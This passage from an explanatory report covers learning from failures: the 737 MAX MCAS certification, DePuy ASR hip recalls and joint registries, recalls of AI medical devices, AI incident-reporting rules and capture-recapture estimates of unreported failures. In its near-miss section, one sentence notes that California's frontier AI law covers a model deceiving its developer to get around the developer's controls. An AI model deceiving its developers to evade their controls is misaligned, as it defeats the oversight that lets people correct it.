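| Simulations in which MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees | It could move it by 2.5 degrees at low speed, because Boeing had raised the limit during development | Repeat the simulation at the new limit |
| A judgement that repeated activations were no worse than one | On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes | Let MCAS keep activating |
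| Pilots who recognise the problem and correct it promptly | Several alarms hid the cause | Simulate the bad sensor and all its alarms, with pilots who do not expect it |

The two investigations differ somewhat on how Boeing assessed the higher limit. According to the NTSB, Boeing reassessed the hazard with pilots in a simulator after extending MCAS to lower speeds. KNKT found that the simulations never covered the full 2.5 degrees. Both can be true if the reassessment did not go up to the new limit.

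The assumption about pilots was a blind spot, because another manufacturer could have followed the same FAA guidance carefully and reached the same wrong classification. Enforcement was also weak. KNKT found that Boeing had not updated its stabiliser safety assessment after raising the limit, and that the FAA had not supervised the company closely enough. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, report an international panel's finding that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

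### Repairing the aircraft and the procedure

The FAA lifted its ban on MAX flights in November 2020. The FAA (2020) explains that MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle rises, and always leaves the pilots enough control to hold the nose up. Boeing made the alert for sensor disagreement standard, as it had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Pilots also had to complete new training, including simulator sessions.

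The FAA also decided that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Checking the aircraft against this requirement revealed an extremely rare computer fault that had played no part in either crash but would have needed a fast response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects the fault and shuts down the false commands it causes.

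Some foreign regulators wanted pilots to be able to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in simulators, running 42 test cases over 15.5 hours. It rejected the idea because pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and pulling the wrong breaker could create new hazards. A similar test, with people carrying out the whole procedure, would have improved the original assessment of MCAS.

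In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The table groups them with the FAA's position 14 months later.

| Recommendation | FAA's position in November 2020 |
|---|---|
| Make Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alarms that a failure can cause, and change the design, procedures or training where needed | Reviewed as part of the return to service |
| Require the same of all other American-certified airliners | Still developing a plan |
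| Tell foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own aircraft | Still developing a plan |
| Develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, then write them into the certification rules (two recommendations) | Would consider them in a wider plan for research and rule changes |
| Develop standards for systems that show pilots the most urgent problem, then require such systems (two recommendations) | The same |

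The FAA therefore had the MAX repaired before it had a plan for other aircraft. Boeing had told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for the flight controls on all its models, so the recommendation on other aircraft may matter more than the one on the MAX. In 2024 the FAA adopted a rule, *System Safety Assessments*, that standardises how manufacturers assess systems such as flight controls. Common criteria should make assessments easier to compare, but somebody still has to check whether ordinary pilots react as the manufacturer expects.

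### Metal hips and the registries that found the fault

A plane crash gets a full investigation, but a failed hip implant can look like one patient's bad luck. A joint registry records each implant and any later operation to replace it (a revision), so it shows both how many implants failed and how many patients were at risk.

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, began selling the ASR metal-on-metal hip implant in 2003. The implant came in two versions, a total hip replacement and a resurfacing, which caps the patient's own bone. In both, a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, with a thin film of fluid between them. If the load falls on the cup's edge, the film can break down and the metal wears much faster, releasing particles that can damage muscle and bone. The ASR's cup was relatively shallow, so the load reached the edge more easily.

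Laboratories test hip implants in a simulator that repeats a walking motion millions of times. The standard test held the cup at the equivalent of about a 45-degree tilt in the body, but surgeons cannot place every cup that precisely. In 2011, Callanan and colleagues reviewed 1,823 hip operations at Massachusetts General Hospital and found that only 63% of the cups were tilted between 30 and 45 degrees. In a 2009 simulator study of metal resurfacings at the University of Leeds, Leslie and colleagues found that wear was about nine times as high at 60 degrees as in the standard position. An implant could therefore do well in the standard test and still wear out quickly in a patient with a steep cup.

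Australia's registry first reported an unusually high revision rate for the ASR in 2007. Its later analysis gave these figures for revisions within five years:

| Version | ASR | Other implants of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Total hip replacement | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% |

DePuy withdrew the ASR hip implant in Australia in December 2009. It recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after the registry for England and Wales found five-year revision rates of 13% for the total hip version and 12% for the resurfacing version. By then about 93,000 people had received one. The global recall came about three years after the first registry signal.

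DePuy had attributed some of the early failures to surgical technique. A registry helps test that explanation because it covers other companies' cups, which surgeons also place imperfectly. If those cups fail much less often, DePuy's design is probably at least part of the problem.

In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips, which companies had been able to sell by showing that they were similar to existing products. A 2018 international standard added a simulator test in which the hip is badly positioned and the load falls on the edge of the cup. Before any patient receives an implant, assessors can now check whether it fails as the ASR did.

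### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls are a rougher source of evidence than registries, but they cover many kinds of product. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

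Seventy-nine of the events (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share reported for all devices cleared through the FDA's usual route. Under that route, a company must show that its device is similar to one already on the market, but it doesn't have to test the device on patients first.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. The missing validation may not have caused the recalls, since a company that skips clinical tests may also be careless in other ways. The researchers relied on public summaries, so some devices may have had unpublished tests. They also excluded software fixes not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up on devices cleared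 after 2022.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, and 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies. But the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no link. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so the second is not a fully independent check. Together they make it plausible that clinical testing would catch some failures earlier, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

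The first study also found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Another possibility is that hospitals use these companies' devices more, which gives faults more chances to appear. The study counted devices but not the patients examined with them, so it can't separate the two explanations.

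### Reporting AI incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must also investigate the cause, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

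The article has little practical effect yet because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Other reporting duties have already begun.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure | Waiting for the high-risk rules |
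| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice gives 2 to 15 days | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 in some cases | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
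| US medical device rules | Manufacturers | Usually 30 days for a death or serious injury | In force |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures in general. The public AI Incident Database accepts voluntary reports but cannot require them, so a failure in a hiring tool or a toy can easily go unreported.

Incident reports also don't include how much a system was used, so they can't be converted into rates. Suppose one chatbot has ten serious incidents in a billion conversations and another has four in 100 million. The second has fewer incidents but four times the rate. Article 73 does not require providers to report usage, so an authority that receives only the reports could investigate the first chatbot before the second. Waymo's safety record is much easier to interpret because the company publishes its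 mileage.

Even a correctly calculated incident rate depends on how many incidents somebody notices. A company that reads its users' complaints carefully will report more incidents than a company that ignores them. Regulators could ask for the amount of use alongside each report, and audit a sample of complaints to estimate how many incidents a company missed.

An incident count can also fall while total losses rise. deVadoss shows that a measure that counts only failures will always favour replacing an AI system with a more reliable alternative, however expensive the alternative is. In an invented example, an AI system fails in 3% of 1,000 tasks, people fail in 1%, and each failure does $100 of harm. Switching to people avoids 20 failures and $2,000 of harm. If people cost $5 more per task, the switch adds $5,000 in costs, so the total loss grows by $3,000.

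### Estimating the failures nobody reported

The two-list method for estimating missing hazards, called capture-recapture, also works for failures that have already happened.

Suppose that a regulator knows of 40 failures of a product and a hospital network knows of 30, with 12 on both lists. The regulator found 12 of the hospitals' 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all failures, its 40 are 40% of the total:

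estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 are missing from both. With numbers this small, the estimate is imprecise even if all the assumptions hold, and the 95% range for the total number of failures is roughly 65 to 130.

As with hazards, the estimate depends on the two lists being independent, but both usually include a larger share of the severe failures than of the mild ones. Suppose there are really 200 failures, 40 severe and 160 mild. The table shows how these failures could produce the same two lists.

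| | Severe (40) | Mild (160) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator finds | 60%, or 24 | 10%, or 16 | 40 |
| Hospitals find | 45%, or 18 | 7.5%, or 12 | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100, half the true number. Estimating severe and mild failures separately would correct the estimate in this example, if the regulator knew how severe each failure was.

The estimate can also be too high. If hospitals stop reporting to the regulator once they have told their own network, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Poor matching has the same effect. If the regulator fails to recognise four of the 12 shared cases, perhaps because the reports give different names for the same AI model, the estimate becomes 40 × 30 / 8 = 150.

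A shared blind spot is worse, because it can't be detected from the counts. Suppose the hiring tool also unfairly rejects 1,000 older applicants, but neither source can detect this. The lists still contain 40 and 30 failures with 12 in common, and the formula still gives 100. A third list can help show whether the other two depend on each other, but it will miss these rejections too unless it finds failures in a different way, for example by testing the tool with matched applications that differ only in age.

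The method is therefore most useful as a warning. If two fairly separate sources hardly overlap, many failures are probably still unknown. A large overlap is weaker evidence that the list is nearly complete.

### Whether people have to be hurt first

The main objection to learning from accidents is that somebody has to be harmed before the test improves. This objection is serious when another method could have found the failure earlier, as the large fire tests did years before Grenfell. For failures that nobody foresaw, studying near misses and limiting how many people use a new product at first can reduce the harm.

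The Lion Air flight on the day before the crash was a near miss. The stall warning ran for about 96 minutes, and the crew landed safely only after switching off the electric trim. The captain reported the instrument problems and said the trim had run the wrong way, but did not mention the stall warning or that the crew had switched off the trim. The airline's safety office did not process the report until it opened the next morning, about two hours after the same aircraft had crashed. KNKT concluded that the flight met the definition of a serious incident, which would have required an official investigation. An earlier warning therefore helps only if the report includes the important facts and somebody can take the product out of use in time.

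The law can encourage people to report near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. Article 73 covers only incidents that lead to harm. California's law also covers some cases in which nobody is hurt but a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

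Limited release reduces the number of people exposed to a failure that testing missed. If DePuy had first given the ASR total hip to 1,000 patients and followed them for five years, a revision rate of 13% would have meant about 130 repeat operations. The same rate among 93,000 patients means roughly 12,000. But limited release would also make other patients wait five years for a new hip that turned out to be better than the old ones.

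The wait can often be shorter for software, because a popular AI model can handle millions of conversations in a day. OpenAI used limited internal release this way with its long-running model. But a few weeks of limited use cannot reveal harm that takes years to develop, such as a child's growing attachment to a talking bear. To find such harm, someone has to keep following the first users after the product goes on general sale, as the hip registries do.
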